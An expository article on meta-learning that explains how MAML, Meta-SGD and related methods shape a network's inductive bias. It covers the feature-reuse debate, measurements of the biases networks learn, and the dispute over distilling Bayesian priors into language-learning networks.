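# Meta-learning as a way to control how models learn, and what a unified theory of it would need

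## What meta-learning is and what it can change about training

Meta-learning, also called "learning to learn," is a branch of machine learning in which one training process adjusts part of another. In ordinary training, an engineer chooses the learning procedure by hand: the starting values of the model's parameters, how each error changes them, and how much each piece of data counts. Meta-learning also trains part of that procedure, scoring each version by how well the models it produces perform.

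Most interest in meta-learning has come from people who want models to learn from few examples. Training the learning procedure also gives some control over what a model concludes, because limited data nearly always fit several conclusions and the procedure determines which one the model reaches. That control matters a good deal if the model has to be reliable in situations its data did not cover.

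### What the data leave open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ. Ordinary training starts from some values, usually random ones. The network produces an output for a training example, and a loss function turns the distance between that output and the right answer into a single number, where lower is better. Calculus gives the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and the training program moves the weights a small step the other way:

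$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After enough steps the loss on the training examples is low, but the network may only have memorised them, so engineers also measure the loss on data held back from training. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 80% of the images used for training, 10% for checking progress along the way and 10% for one final test. A good final score is evidence that the network can classify new photographs of cats and dogs, but not that it can tell cats from horses.

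Held-out data measure generalisation but don't explain where it comes from. Suppose a learner has to work out a rule for making strings from the examples "a", "aa" and "aaa". The rule could allow any number of a's, or only these three strings, and both rules fit the examples perfectly. A learner's inductive bias is everything, apart from the data, that determines how it generalises, including which of these rules it chooses. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) starts from Tom Mitchell's older definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is not an error, because a learner without it could not generalise beyond its examples.

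Bayesian inference quantifies this. A Bayesian learner gives every hypothesis a probability before the data arrive (the prior), then multiplies it by how probable the data are under that hypothesis. Suppose the list yields each of its three strings a third of the time, and the open-ended rule adds one "a" at a time, stopping after each with probability 1/2, so that "a" has probability 1/2, "aa" 1/4 and "aaa" 1/8. The three observations together have probability 1/27 under the list and 1/64 under the open-ended rule. They favor the list by a factor of about 2.4, which a modest prior preference for the open-ended rule can outweigh. After thirty strings, ten of each, the factor is about 5,600 and only a very strong prior preference could outweigh it, so the learner's bias matters most when data are scarce.

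Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* that no learning algorithm beats another on average over all possible problems, so a learner that does well on some problems must have assumptions that happen to fit them. Their running example is a biologist who has found three specimens of a new insect, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. The plain average is 14.3 cm. If the mean lengths of insect species cluster around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm, Bayes' rule lowers the forecast to 13.8 cm. If the standard deviation of species means were only 1 cm, the same three specimens would give a forecast of 11.9 cm.

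Meta-learning is an indirect way to set a neural network's inductive bias, which nobody knows how to set by editing the weights directly. That bias results from the architecture, starting weights, update rule and data together, whereas a Bayesian modeler writes the prior down and can change it.

### Inner loop and outer loop

In meta-learning, a task is one learning problem, made up of data to learn from and a measure of success on further data. Training tasks come from a task distribution, and future tasks are assumed to come from it too. The inner loop is ordinary learning on one task. The outer loop adjusts the inner loop based on how well that learning went, and the parts it adjusts are called meta-parameters, written ω.

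*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) describes one such pair of loops, called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). The tasks are artificial languages, each defined by a rule for making strings. The outer loop keeps a network M. In each episode, the program draws a language from the distribution and two sets of sentences from that language. It copies M into a temporary network M′ and trains M′ on one set in the ordinary way. Then it tests M′ on the other set and uses the errors to change the original M so that a fresh copy would learn this language better. The program discards M′ and begins the next episode with a new language. The result is a set of starting weights from which, if training has worked, a network can learn a new language of the same sort from few examples.

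If most languages in the distribution repeat things without limit, the test set that follows the three strings "a, aa, aaa" will often contain "aaaa", so starting weights that lead a copy to predict "aaaa" will score well. If most of the languages are short lists instead, starting weights that make "aaaa" less likely will score better. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that whoever controls the languages controls the bias, provided MAML succeeds, which has to be tested empirically.

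### The working formula

The outer loop looks for the meta-parameters that solve

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}_T\big(A_\omega(D_T)\big)\Big]$$

- T is a task, and p(T) is the task distribution.
- D_T is the training data that task T supplies.
- A_ω is the learning procedure, with its adjustable part set to ω. It takes in data and gives back a model.
- A_ω(D_T) is therefore the model that results when the procedure runs on the data of task T. Everything inside these brackets is inner loop.
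- L_T is that model's loss on new data from the same task.
- E is the average over tasks drawn from p(T), and "arg min" picks out the ω for which the average is lowest. Those two belong to the outer loop.

*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) gives nearly the same formulation, but writes the procedure as g and calls ω "meta-knowledge". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same structure but calls the outer loop's quantities hyperparameters, an older word for the settings of a training run.

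The loss has to be measured on new data, because otherwise a procedure that memorised D_T would score best. Each task therefore has a support set, which the model learns from, and a query set, which tests what it learned. The outer loop uses the query sets repeatedly, so an independent test needs whole tasks that the outer loop has never used. Huisman and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for images, in which separate pools of tasks are used for meta-training, tuning the meta-learner and the final evaluation, and no class of object appears in more than one pool. In a "5-way, 1-shot" task, the model gets five classes and one labelled picture of each. During the final evaluation, ω stays fixed but the model may still change its own weights θ, because the evaluation measures its ability to learn.

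Hoppmann and Scholz extend their cats-and-dogs example to many kinds of animal, with only ten pictures of each. That is too little data for an ordinary classifier. But telling cats from horses takes much the same skills as telling cats from dogs (finding the animal, looking at its ears and nose, following its outline), and ω can carry these shared skills from task to task.

The average in the formula has two weaknesses. A bias that helps on common tasks can hurt on rare ones and still have the best mean score. Researchers also don't have p(T) itself, only a finite collection of tasks, and when that collection is small, meta-overfitting is fairly common. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes this failure as a bias that confines the model too tightly around solutions to the tasks in the collection, and so does not carry over to others. The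 paper also allows for meta-learning on a single dataset split in several ways, but definitions of the field differ on this and other points.

### What the outer loop can adjust

The formula leaves ω open, and different choices give different kinds of control.

- Starting weights. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, and ω is the place where it begins. This controls which solutions lie within reach of a few steps on little data; a long run on plenty of data can travel further from the start.
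- The update rule. Here ω is the formula, or the small network, that turns errors or rewards into changes of the model. It controls how the model responds to each piece of evidence, whatever weights it happens to have at the time.
- Data weights and settings. With one number per training example, or per source, the outer loop controls which evidence counts and how much. Learning rates and penalties on large weights belong here too, and govern how far the model goes in fitting that evidence.
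- All the weights of a network that learns in context. In-context learning means improvement at a task from examples in the input, with the weights unchanged. The outer loop then controls the entire learning procedure, including whatever plays the part of a prior.

Hospedales and colleagues add the inner loop's own loss function, and Binz and colleagues the prior of an explicit probabilistic model.

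The in-context case is the least intuitive, because the inner loop contains no visible training. Binz and colleagues built a small example for the insect problem. They drew imaginary species from the distribution given above, gave a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory) the lengths of a few specimens, and adjusted its weights so that it assigned high probability to the next length. They then fixed the weights. When they gave the network a new series of lengths, its forecasts closely resembled those of exact Bayesian inference. Training to improve the forecasts' average score pushes the network towards Bayesian inference, because no forecaster can score better when averaged over the species. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that training will reach exact Bayesian inference, though in practice it often comes close.

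Large language models do something similar on a scale where nobody lays out the tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes pre-training OpenAI's GPT-3 on a huge body of text as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner one. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in its input and 71.2% with a larger set of examples. The paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pre-training, and uses "meta-learning" to cover both.

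A language model has a bias of its own when it learns from examples in its prompt, and that bias can be measured and changed. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 input-output pairs from an unknown function and asked them to predict the next output. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions with a known smoothness, so they could compute what a learner with the correct prior would predict. The models' errors were generally close to that learner's and well below those of a rule that copies the nearest example. Their predictions were more consistent with jagged functions than with smooth ones, even when the true function was smooth.

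That last finding is weaker than it first appears, because a Gaussian process with the correct smooth prior also looked "jagged" on the same test. This happened because jagged priors spread their probability widely. After Akata and colleagues corrected for this, the models' guesses fitted smoother functions better in some cases, but still leaned towards functions that vary over short distances. They then trained a small set of added weights on examples from smooth functions, and the models' predictions shifted towards smooth functions with both supervised training and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

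### A short history

The idea first appears in machine learning in Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He wanted a system that would solve a problem, improve its strategies for solving it, and then improve the way it made those improvements. He conceded that the computers of the day were far too weak and that his results showed no concrete case of it. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) recounts that versions trained by gradient descent followed in the early 1990s, and that in 2001 Sepp Hochreiter trained a recurrent network that could learn any quadratic function of two variables from examples. *Learning to Learn* (Thrun and Pratt, 1998) introduced a book-length collection on the subject. The modern wave dates from about 2016, when Vinyals and colleagues cut the ImageNet photo collection down to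 a 100-class benchmark for few-shot learning and Duan and colleagues trained recurrent networks that learn from reward within their own memory. Finn, Abbeel and Levine published MAML in 2017. Since GPT-3, learning in context has become routine in large language models, mostly without anyone designing a task distribution for it.

### Where guesswork remains

Data alone justify no generalisation, and learning the bias from data does not solve this problem, as Baxter (2020) explains in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (a chapter from a 1998 collection, later posted online). The outer loop can only choose among the biases it is offered, and somebody has to guess which to offer. Baxter calls this guess the "hyper-bias". If the outer loop searches for a small set of useful features and the tasks have no such set in common, every bias it finds will be poor. Baxter thinks the hyper-bias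 can be a much weaker assumption than a bias chosen directly, because it is easier to suppose that good features exist than to name them. He also proved bounds on how many tasks are enough, under assumptions about where the tasks come from.

The difficulty with "a, aa, aaa" returns one level up. The training tasks are now the data, many different biases may do equally well on them, and the outer loop responds only to the score. So any attempt to control learning this way raises the questions of whether the learner gets the bias its designers intended or a different one that earns the same score on the training tasks, and whether that bias holds on new tasks.

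## Learned starting weights and how far they override the architecture

MAML changes a network's starting weights but not its architecture, the pattern of layers and connections that an engineer fixes in advance. Researchers have usually looked first to the architecture to explain a network's inductive bias. If most of that bias can come from the starting weights instead, then anyone who can write suitable training tasks can change how a network generalises without inventing a new kind of network.

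### How MAML finds a start

In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) designed the method to work with any model that learns by gradient descent. As with McCoy and Griffiths' artificial languages, the program adapts a copy of the starting weights θ to each task and tests the copy on fresh examples. One inner step of size α on task i gives the copy the weights θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the loss on that task. The outer loop adds up the copies' test losses over a batch of tasks and moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the sum.

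That last move is the unusual one. The losses belong to the adapted weights, but the program needs to know how they would change if the start changed, so it has to differentiate through the inner step. For one inner step the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i') = (I - \alpha H_i)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the task's loss at θ. These measure curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Computing with them is expensive. Finn and colleagues tried leaving them out, and accuracy on MiniImageNet (the 100-class photo benchmark, here with five classes and one picture of each) went from 48.7% to 48.1%, while the computation ran about a third faster. They suggest that networks of this type are nearly linear over short distances, so that most of the curvature is close to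 zero anyway.

The simplest test in the MAML paper used sine waves. Each task was one wave with its own height and phase, and the network had to predict the whole curve from five or ten points. A network trained in the ordinary way on all the waves at once had been given contradictory answers for the same input and could not recover the shape from so few points. The MAML network could fill in the half of the curve where it had no points. It also kept improving over further steps, although the outer loop had only evaluated it after one step.

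### Two tasks and one weight

The difference between MAML and ordinary joint training shows up in a model with a single weight θ and two tasks:

$$L_1(\theta) = \tfrac12\theta^2 \qquad L_2(\theta) = \tfrac12\cdot 4\,(\theta-1)^2$$

The first task's loss has its minimum at θ = 0 and curvature 1. The second task's loss has its minimum at θ = 1 and curvature 4, so it rises four times as steeply. Joint training minimises the unweighted sum of the two losses. Setting the derivative θ + 4(θ − 1) to zero gives θ = 0.8, which is closer to the second task's minimum.

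With one inner step of size 0.2, θ moves to 0.8θ on the first task, which removes a fifth of the distance to the solution. On the second task, the step removes four fifths of the distance because the gradient is larger. The losses after the step are therefore 0.32θ² and 0.08(θ − 1)², and their sum is lowest at θ = 0.2.

| Start | Summed loss with no step | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
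| 0.8 (joint training) | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| 0.2 (MAML) | 1.30 | 0.064 |

MAML's start is three times worse if nobody adapts the model and three times better if somebody does. No start is best in general. A developer has to know how much adaptation will follow, and a model that one user fine-tunes and another uses as it comes can't have the ideal start for both. (Dropping the second derivatives matters here, unlike on MiniImageNet: the shortcut ends at θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.10 after the step.)

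Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, worked out the general rule for linear regression, where both methods take a weighted average of the tasks' solutions. Joint training weights a task by its curvature ρ, and MAML, ignoring the noise from small samples, weights it by ρ(1 − αρ)². In the example, the weights are 1 and 4 for joint training and 0.64 and 0.16 for MAML. Collins and colleagues call a task "hard" if gradient descent solves it slowly. MAML starts near the hard tasks' solutions because one step can deal with the easy tasks from far away. They proved that MAML gains much over joint training only if the tasks differ in hardness and the hard tasks' solutions are close together and far from the centre of the easy tasks' solutions. If the hard tasks' solutions are scattered, no single start is near them all, and MAML's extra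 computation brings little improvement.

### Learning the step sizes too

In the example the inner step size was simply given. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, let the outer loop learn it, with a separate value for every weight:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \circ \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

α is a list as long as θ, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Some weights can then change a lot in response to an error while others hardly change, so the step need not point straight down the gradient. The outer loop trains θ and α together. On a sine-wave test with five points per task, the mean squared error fell from 1.13 with MAML to 0.90 with this method, and with twenty points it fell from 0.48 to 0.31. On MiniImageNet with one picture per class, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 50.5%, which is within the margins of error.

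In the two-task example, Meta-SGD can bring the loss on both tasks to exactly zero after one step, either by starting at 0 with a step size of 0.25 or by starting at 1 with a step size of 1. Both options score equally well in the outer loop, so two tasks are too few to determine which learner it will produce. The two learners can behave very differently on a third task. If its solution is at θ = 3 and its curvature is 4, the first learner reaches 3 exactly, while the second overshoots to 9, for a loss of 72. If the curvature is 1 instead, the second learner reaches 3 and the first stops at 0.75.

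### Fast adaptation or reusable features

Finn and colleagues interpreted their method in two ways. The starting weights might hold features that suit many tasks, so that only the top of the network has to change, or they might be weights that small changes can improve greatly. The second interpretation applies to the two-task example, which has no features to reuse.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether image networks adapt to a new task by changing their features or by reusing them. They separated the head, the final layer that assigns labels, from the body, the four layers below it that turn pixels into features. The head has to change with every task, since the output for "frog" in one task may mean "boat" in the next. So they trained networks with MAML on MiniImageNet, then froze only the body during the test tasks. Accuracy fell from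 46.9% to 46.3% with one picture per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5.

If the body hardly changes in the inner loop, the inner loop doesn't need to adapt it. Raghu and colleagues built a version of MAML called ANIL ("almost no inner loop") that adapts only the head, in both training and testing, and it came within about two points of MAML on MiniImageNet. They could also discard the head after training and classify each new picture by how closely its features resembled those of the labelled ones, which gave 48.0% and 62.2% accuracy. Adapting the head during training mattered a good deal, though. When a body was trained on all the tasks at once, with no head adapting to each, its features scored 26.5% on one-picture tasks,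 below the 32.9% of an untrained network with random weights.

That is good evidence about MAML on MiniImageNet, but the replies dispute whether the result comes from MAML or from the dataset. In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) did the reverse of ANIL, freezing the head in the inner loop and adapting only the body. If only reusable features mattered, this should not have improved accuracy. With five pictures per class, accuracy rose from MAML's 61.8% to 66.5% on MiniImageNet, and from 53.2% to 75.2% on a benchmark of car models. The gain was also large across domains, where networks meta-trained on cars and tested on MiniImageNet scored 44.5%, against 30.6% for MAML. Oh and colleagues concede that their settings suited BOIL better than its rivals, but report that BOIL is still more accurate when each method has its own best settings.

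Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, left MAML unchanged but changed the tasks. They generated target functions from random networks whose lower layers varied more between tasks than the top layer did, so that a learner with fixed features would do badly. On a scale where 0 means that adaptation leaves the features unchanged, MAML networks had scored about 0.1 on MiniImageNet but scored 0.36 on 200 of the new functions. These networks also overfitted to their 200 tasks, and the overfitting disappeared when the supply of tasks was unlimited. However, the unlimited tasks were sine waves rather than the kind of functions in the finite set, which weakens the comparison.

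MAML reuses features when that is enough to solve the training tasks, as it is on most of the standard image benchmarks, and adapts them when it isn't. In 2026, Hoppmann and Scholz still describe MAML as learning good features more than starting weights that can change quickly. They cite a reinforcement-learning comparison on tasks from outside the training distribution, where MAML earned a reward of about −500 and methods that learn within a network's memory earned about −100.

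### Four architectures on three kinds of task

The most direct comparison of starting weights with architecture comes from Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. They meta-trained 430 models of four common types:

- multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next
- convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image
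- LSTMs, recurrent networks with a gated memory
- Transformers, the type behind today's language models, which relate every part of the input to every other part

Each type came in 16 sizes. Bencomo and colleagues trained them with Meta-SGD, allowing one inner step per task, and picked the best size on unseen training tasks. They repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same networks from random starting weights for up to 200 steps with AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimiser.

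In the concept-learning task, a hidden rule divided 16 objects into two groups. The objects differed in colour, shape, size and pattern, and the network saw them either as pictures or as strings of four bits. The few-shot task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 characters to tell apart and five examples of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the concept task and 5% on the few-shot task. The table shows the concept-learning results for pictures with five labelled examples. The networks with random starting weights had 200 training steps.

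| Architecture | Concepts, random start | Concepts, learned start | Omniglot, random start | Omniglot, learned on all alphabets | Omniglot, learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 63.5% | 82.3% | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| CNN | 71.7% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

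On the concept-learning task, learned starting weights nearly erased the differences between architectures. With ten labelled examples, across both kinds of input, accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 85.9% with random starting weights and from 93.5% to 94.7% with learned ones. The test concepts came from the same grammar as the training concepts, so the conditions were ideal for meta-learning.

Results on Omniglot were more mixed. The Transformer's accuracy rose from 11.9%, not far above guessing, to 89.6%, well above that of a CNN with random starting weights. A CNN's filters have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a shape is the same wherever it appears. The Transformer evidently got much of the benefit of those assumptions from its starting weights and step sizes, but the LSTM did not, and stayed at 26%. When the meta-training characters came only from ancient alphabets,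 the CNN kept 95% of its accuracy and the Transformer 62%. The Transformer's learned assumptions may hold only for alphabets like those in its meta-training, whereas the CNN's built-in ones hold for any alphabet. The number of alphabets doesn't explain the loss, since the ancient set had twelve and meta-training on five European ones barely lowered accuracy.

The paper's framing is open to question because Meta-SGD learns step sizes as well as starting weights. The meta-learned models differ from the randomly initialized ones in both, so the gains can't be attributed to the starting weights alone.

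In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) applied plain MAML to a problem that researchers had attributed to architecture. A CNN has to report whether two shapes in an image are the same. Earlier CNNs had generalised so poorly to new kinds of shape that people doubted the architecture could do it. Gupta and colleagues trained CNNs conventionally and with MAML on the same images, which covered ten kinds of shape. Conventionally trained CNNs averaged about 50%, which is chance, while a six-layer CNN trained with MAML was almost perfect. It also reached about 95% on most kinds of shape held out of meta-training. But a two-layer CNN stayed at chance on most tasks even with MAML, so the architecture still matters. The comparison was also not quite even, because the MAML networks could train on four to ten labelled examples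 of each task before answering.

### A strong bias on the wrong tasks

Bencomo and colleagues' remaining task was modular arithmetic. The function x mod m gives the remainder when x is divided by m, so its graph repeatedly climbs from 0 to m − 1 and drops back to 0. The network received noisy values of one such function for inputs between 0 and 99 and had to reproduce the curve.

In one version, the outer loop trained on odd values of m up to 40 and the test used the even ones. Given 20 points, the meta-trained networks had mean squared errors between 0.9 and 2.5 on the new functions. These errors were several times larger than on the odd values, but networks with random starting weights still had errors of 5 to 35 after ten steps. Every test value except 40 lies between two training values, so for those the networks only had to interpolate.

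In the other version the outer loop trained on m from 1 to 20 and the test used 21 to 40. These are the errors with 100 points:

| Network and input | Learned start, m from 1 to 20 | Learned start, m from 21 to 40 | Random start, ten steps, m from 21 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, images | 0.09 | 53.9 | 31.1 |
| CNN, images | 0.13 | 55.0 | 29.2 |
| LSTM, images | 0.04 | 92.2 | 49.0 |
| Transformer, images | 0.16 | 84.4 | 39.7 |
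| MLP, bits | 0.10 | 52.4 | 25.1 |
| LSTM, bits | 0.02 | 112.8 | 21.8 |
| Transformer, bits | 0.20 | 77.7 | 38.2 |

Every meta-trained network had an error above 50 and did worse than the same type of network after ten steps from a random start. The result was the same with 20 or 40 points, so the learned start did worse in all 21 comparisons. A horizontal line through each function's average would have an error of about 80, which is lower than the LSTMs' error.

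Lack of data can't be the reason, because with 100 points the networks had a slightly noisy value of the function at every input from 0 to 99 and still got it wrong. The LSTM on bits got worse as its data increased, from 99 with 20 points to 113 with 100. Bencomo and colleagues plotted some of an LSTM's curves, which appear to have the short teeth of the training functions even though the data clearly have longer ones.

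In the first section's "a, aa, aaa" example, thirty strings were enough to overcome almost any prior preference. Data could not do that here, because the starting weights and step sizes together determine which functions the network can reach in one step. The outer loop had selected them for reaching functions with teeth up to 20 long, and its score did not depend on whether the network could still reach functions with longer teeth. The random starts were not specialised in this way and could follow the data, though slowly. They also got ten steps while the learned starts got one, and more steps might have let some of the meta-trained networks follow the data too.

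The LSTM on bits had the lowest error of all on the familiar tasks, with m up to 20, and the highest above that, so a developer who chose between these models by the usual validation would have picked the worst one for the new tasks. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that starting weights can override architecture in some settings, but that architectural differences persist when a network has to generalise far beyond its meta-training tasks. The results on ancient alphabets support the second conclusion. The architectures also differed on modular arithmetic, but none came close to solving the problem.

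### Measuring a network's bias

It would be better to find out about such a bias before the new tasks arrive. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits* (Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham, 2023) does this by taking a fixed learner and searching for tasks it is good at, whereas MAML searches for a good learner for a given set of tasks. The reasoning is that a learner is biased towards the functions it generalises with low error.

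A second network, the labeller, assigns a number to every input and so defines a function. The learner starts afresh, trains on about 30 of these labelled points and predicts the labels of the rest. The program then adjusts the labeller to reduce the learner's errors, and repeats. Without a further constraint, the labeller would give every input the same label, so a penalty forces the labels to spread out evenly between −1 and 1. Dorrell and colleagues find further functions by training more labellers, each with a penalty for overlapping with the earlier ones.

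The method was first tested on learners whose bias mathematicians can already derive. For linear regression it found straight-line functions, and for a kind of regression on fixed features it found the smooth functions that theory predicts. It can also compare two learners by searching for a function that one generalises well and the other badly, although this becomes unreliable when the two are alike. The basic method was also applied to a model of the circuit that fruit flies use to judge smells, in which the wiring groups certain inputs together. This grouping made the model generalise from one input to others in its group only if all the connections from the inputs were excitatory, which would have been hard to guess from the wiring diagram.

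The output is a set of functions that someone still has to interpret. This is easy when a function can be plotted as a curve, but Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting a function that assigns numbers to photographs may be as hard as the original problem.

Li, Grant and Griffiths proposed a more readable summary in *Meta-Learning Inductive Biases of Learning Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2021) and developed it in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (2022). They train many networks of one type on a family of datasets and collect their predictions on further inputs. Then they look for the Gaussian process (the probability distribution over functions described in the first section) that makes those predictions most probable. Its settings have plain meanings, such as how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs stop resembling each other. When networks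 were trained on sums of sine waves, the fitted process showed that they learned slow waves before fast ones, a known tendency of such networks. For very deep untrained networks, it showed outputs that change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

The fitted settings also give some indication of which networks will generalise. Li, Grant and Griffiths fitted one process to the training data and another to the networks' predictions, then compared how strongly each input variable mattered in the two. A closer match went with a smaller gap between training and test error, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.86 across datasets. In a larger trial, with 32 combinations of network settings, the relation held within five of seven datasets. So far they have used the method only on regression with simple feed-forward networks, and it requires training a great many of them. For trained networks, the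 fitted process reflects the datasets as well as the networks' inductive bias, so it describes how a type of network behaves on that family of problems and may not apply to others.

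## Putting a chosen Bayesian prior into a network, and the dispute over whether it works

Dorrell and colleagues and Li, Grant and Griffiths both start from a network and work out its bias. McCoy and Griffiths instead write down a bias as a Bayesian prior and then try to train a network to have it, a method they call inductive bias distillation. The final version of their paper came out in *Nature Communications* in 2025. If the method works, a developer can decide in advance which conclusions a network should prefer when it has little data, and state that decision in a form other people can read. Two groups of critics deny that the resulting networks have the prior McCoy and Griffiths wrote down, and one group also disputes that the networks generalise well.

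### From a written prior to starting weights

The first step is to write a prior over formal languages, the rule-based artificial languages described earlier. McCoy and Griffiths build each language's rules from small pieces called primitives. One primitive joins strings, another picks one of two strings at random, and a third, "plus", repeats a string one or more times. For example, the rule "an A, then one or more C's, then either F or B" gives the language ACF, ACB, ACCF, ACCB and so on.

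The "plus" primitive also specifies where each new copy goes. Adding copies of AB at the start gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB. Inserting them in the middle gives AB, AABB, AAABBB, a language usually written AnBn. A learner has to count the A's to know when an AnBn string should end. Another primitive, synchrony, links distant parts of a string, as in ACCDACCD, where the second half copies the first.

A program combines these primitives at random, and rules with few primitives come up more often than rules with many. The bias McCoy and Griffiths want is therefore a preference for languages with short descriptions in these particular primitives.

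The second step is to sample 25,000 languages from this distribution. In the third, MAML trains the starting weights of an LSTM that predicts the next symbol in a string. For each language, a copy of the network trains on 10 to 200 strings. The program tests the copy after every ten strings, so the outer loop favours starting weights that do well at each stage, not only at the end. McCoy and Griffiths also tried Transformers, which acquired the bias less well. They suspect that LSTMs are better at some of the operations that the primitives require.

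McCoy and Griffiths started from a Bayesian learner that Yang and Piantadosi (2022) describe in *One model for the learning of language*. It searches for short programs that could have produced the strings it has received, and it can learn AnBn, balanced brackets and many other languages. But its prior was unusable for distillation. When McCoy and Griffiths drew 10,000 languages from it, 94.4% contained only one string. A learner that can compute with the prior directly needs only a little data to rule out these trivial languages, but nearly all the training of a network that only gets samples would go to them. So McCoy and Griffiths wrote a different prior, in which interesting languages are common. Relying on samples limits the method, because a hypothesis that matters but almost never comes up in the sample can't have much effect on the starting weights.

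### What the trained networks could do

The main test used the 56 formal languages on which Yang and Piantadosi had evaluated their learner. None of these languages appeared in the meta-training. The networks trained on between 1 and 10,000 strings of each language. McCoy and Griffiths scored them with an F-score, which reflects both whether the network's 25 most probable strings belong to the language and whether the network produces the language's 25 most probable strings.

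An LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The meta-trained LSTM needed about as many as the Bayesian learner and was far quicker, taking between 10 milliseconds and five minutes to learn one language after meta-training, compared with between one minute and seven days for the Bayesian learner.

The similar scores are weaker evidence for a distilled prior than they seem. The Bayesian learner in this comparison used its original primitives because it did worse when McCoy and Griffiths gave it their own, so the two learners were never meant to have the same prior. The comparison shows that the network learns from about as little data as a good Bayesian learner, but it can't show that the network has a particular prior.

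Yang and Piantadosi's program can't handle a natural language in a reasonable time, but a network can. McCoy and Griffiths trained theirs on 8.6 million words spoken by English-speaking parents to their children. They had to replace the input and output layers because the formal languages had at most ten symbols, while the English text had 17,096 different words. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next word is roughly as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely words. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, compared with 24.4 for a standard method that counts five-word sequences.

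A difference of 0.09 is tiny, although it was consistent over 40 runs. McCoy and Griffiths point out that a bias should have little effect when data are plentiful, so they also trained networks on less text. In the 2023 preprint, the largest network trained on half the text had a perplexity of 22.7 with the distilled bias and 23.4 without it. Halving the text had raised the ordinary network's perplexity by about 3.7 points, so the distilled bias offset 0.7 points of that increase. The biggest gain came from a very small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, where the bias lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

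*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* (Bowers, 2025) disputes that these simulations show rapid learning of English. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) adds that the method does not make language models much more data-efficient. Both papers are right about English, because the tenfold saving applies to formal languages and the perplexities show nothing close to it.

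The effect is concentrated in sentences with repeated structure, which is more interesting than its size. McCoy and Griffiths tested whether the networks gave higher probability to a valid sentence ending than to an invalid one, as in "The book on the chair is blue" (valid) and "The book was on the chair is blue" (invalid). Adding phrases ("on the chair in the room by the kitchen") makes the task harder, and the meta-trained networks held up better than ordinary ones on most of the twelve tests of this type. The "plus" primitive should help networks handle this repeated structure. When McCoy and Griffiths left these items out of their own two test sets, most of the advantage disappeared. On semantically plausible sentences, the accuracies became 73.1% for the meta-trained networks and 73.3% for the ordinary ones.

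### How stopping early can act as a prior

A Bayesian prior gives a probability to every hypothesis, whereas MAML produces a single set of starting weights. To connect the two, McCoy and Griffiths cite *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018), which argues that MAML is a form of Bayesian inference. The intuition is that a few steps of gradient descent can't move the weights far, so they stay near their starting values, much as they would under a prior centred on those values.

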